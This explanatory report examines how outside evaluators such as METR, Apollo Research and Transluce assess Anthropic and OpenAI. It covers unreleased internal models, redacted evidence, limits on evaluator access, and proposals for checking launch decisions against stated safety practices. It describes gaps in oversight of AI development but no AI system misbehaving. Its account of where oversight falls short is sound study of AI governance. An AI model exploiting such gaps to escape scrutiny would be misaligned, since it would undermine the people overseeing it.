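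The Indian Express reports that METR learned of three unreleased models that had finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. So at least one model had been finished but unreleased for more than three months when METR published its findings on 5 November. Release dates would not have shown this delay. They also would not have shown the full speed-up, because the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once it included the newest internal models, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But a completion date alone doesn't show why a model is unreleased. It might need a safeguard, cost too much to run, or never have been meant for customers.

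METR had deep access, but it wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. Those concerns would apply less to a list of old launch plans than to research methods.

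OpenAI gives its evaluators less access. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Under the November agreements, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, and Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved.

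Mowshowitz points out that none of the four OpenAI assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says that embedded evaluators can find out whether a company follows the deployment practices it claims to. To do that, an evaluator would have to read the records of launch decisions.

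Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives Apollo the right to publicly explain the limits it worked under. If OpenAI refused to share its launch plans with an evaluator with this right, outsiders could at least learn of the refusal.

The most relevant plan is a second assessment by Transluce, which would last about eight weeks in early 2027. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI and Transluce intend it to include information on how evaluation results inform release decisions. If that information covers individual launches, Transluce could see whether a good result for a safeguard was followed by an earlier release date. At its recent pace, OpenAI would launch only one or two models in eight weeks, so Transluce would also need records of past decisions. Comparing OpenAI with Google or Meta would require the same records from those companies.
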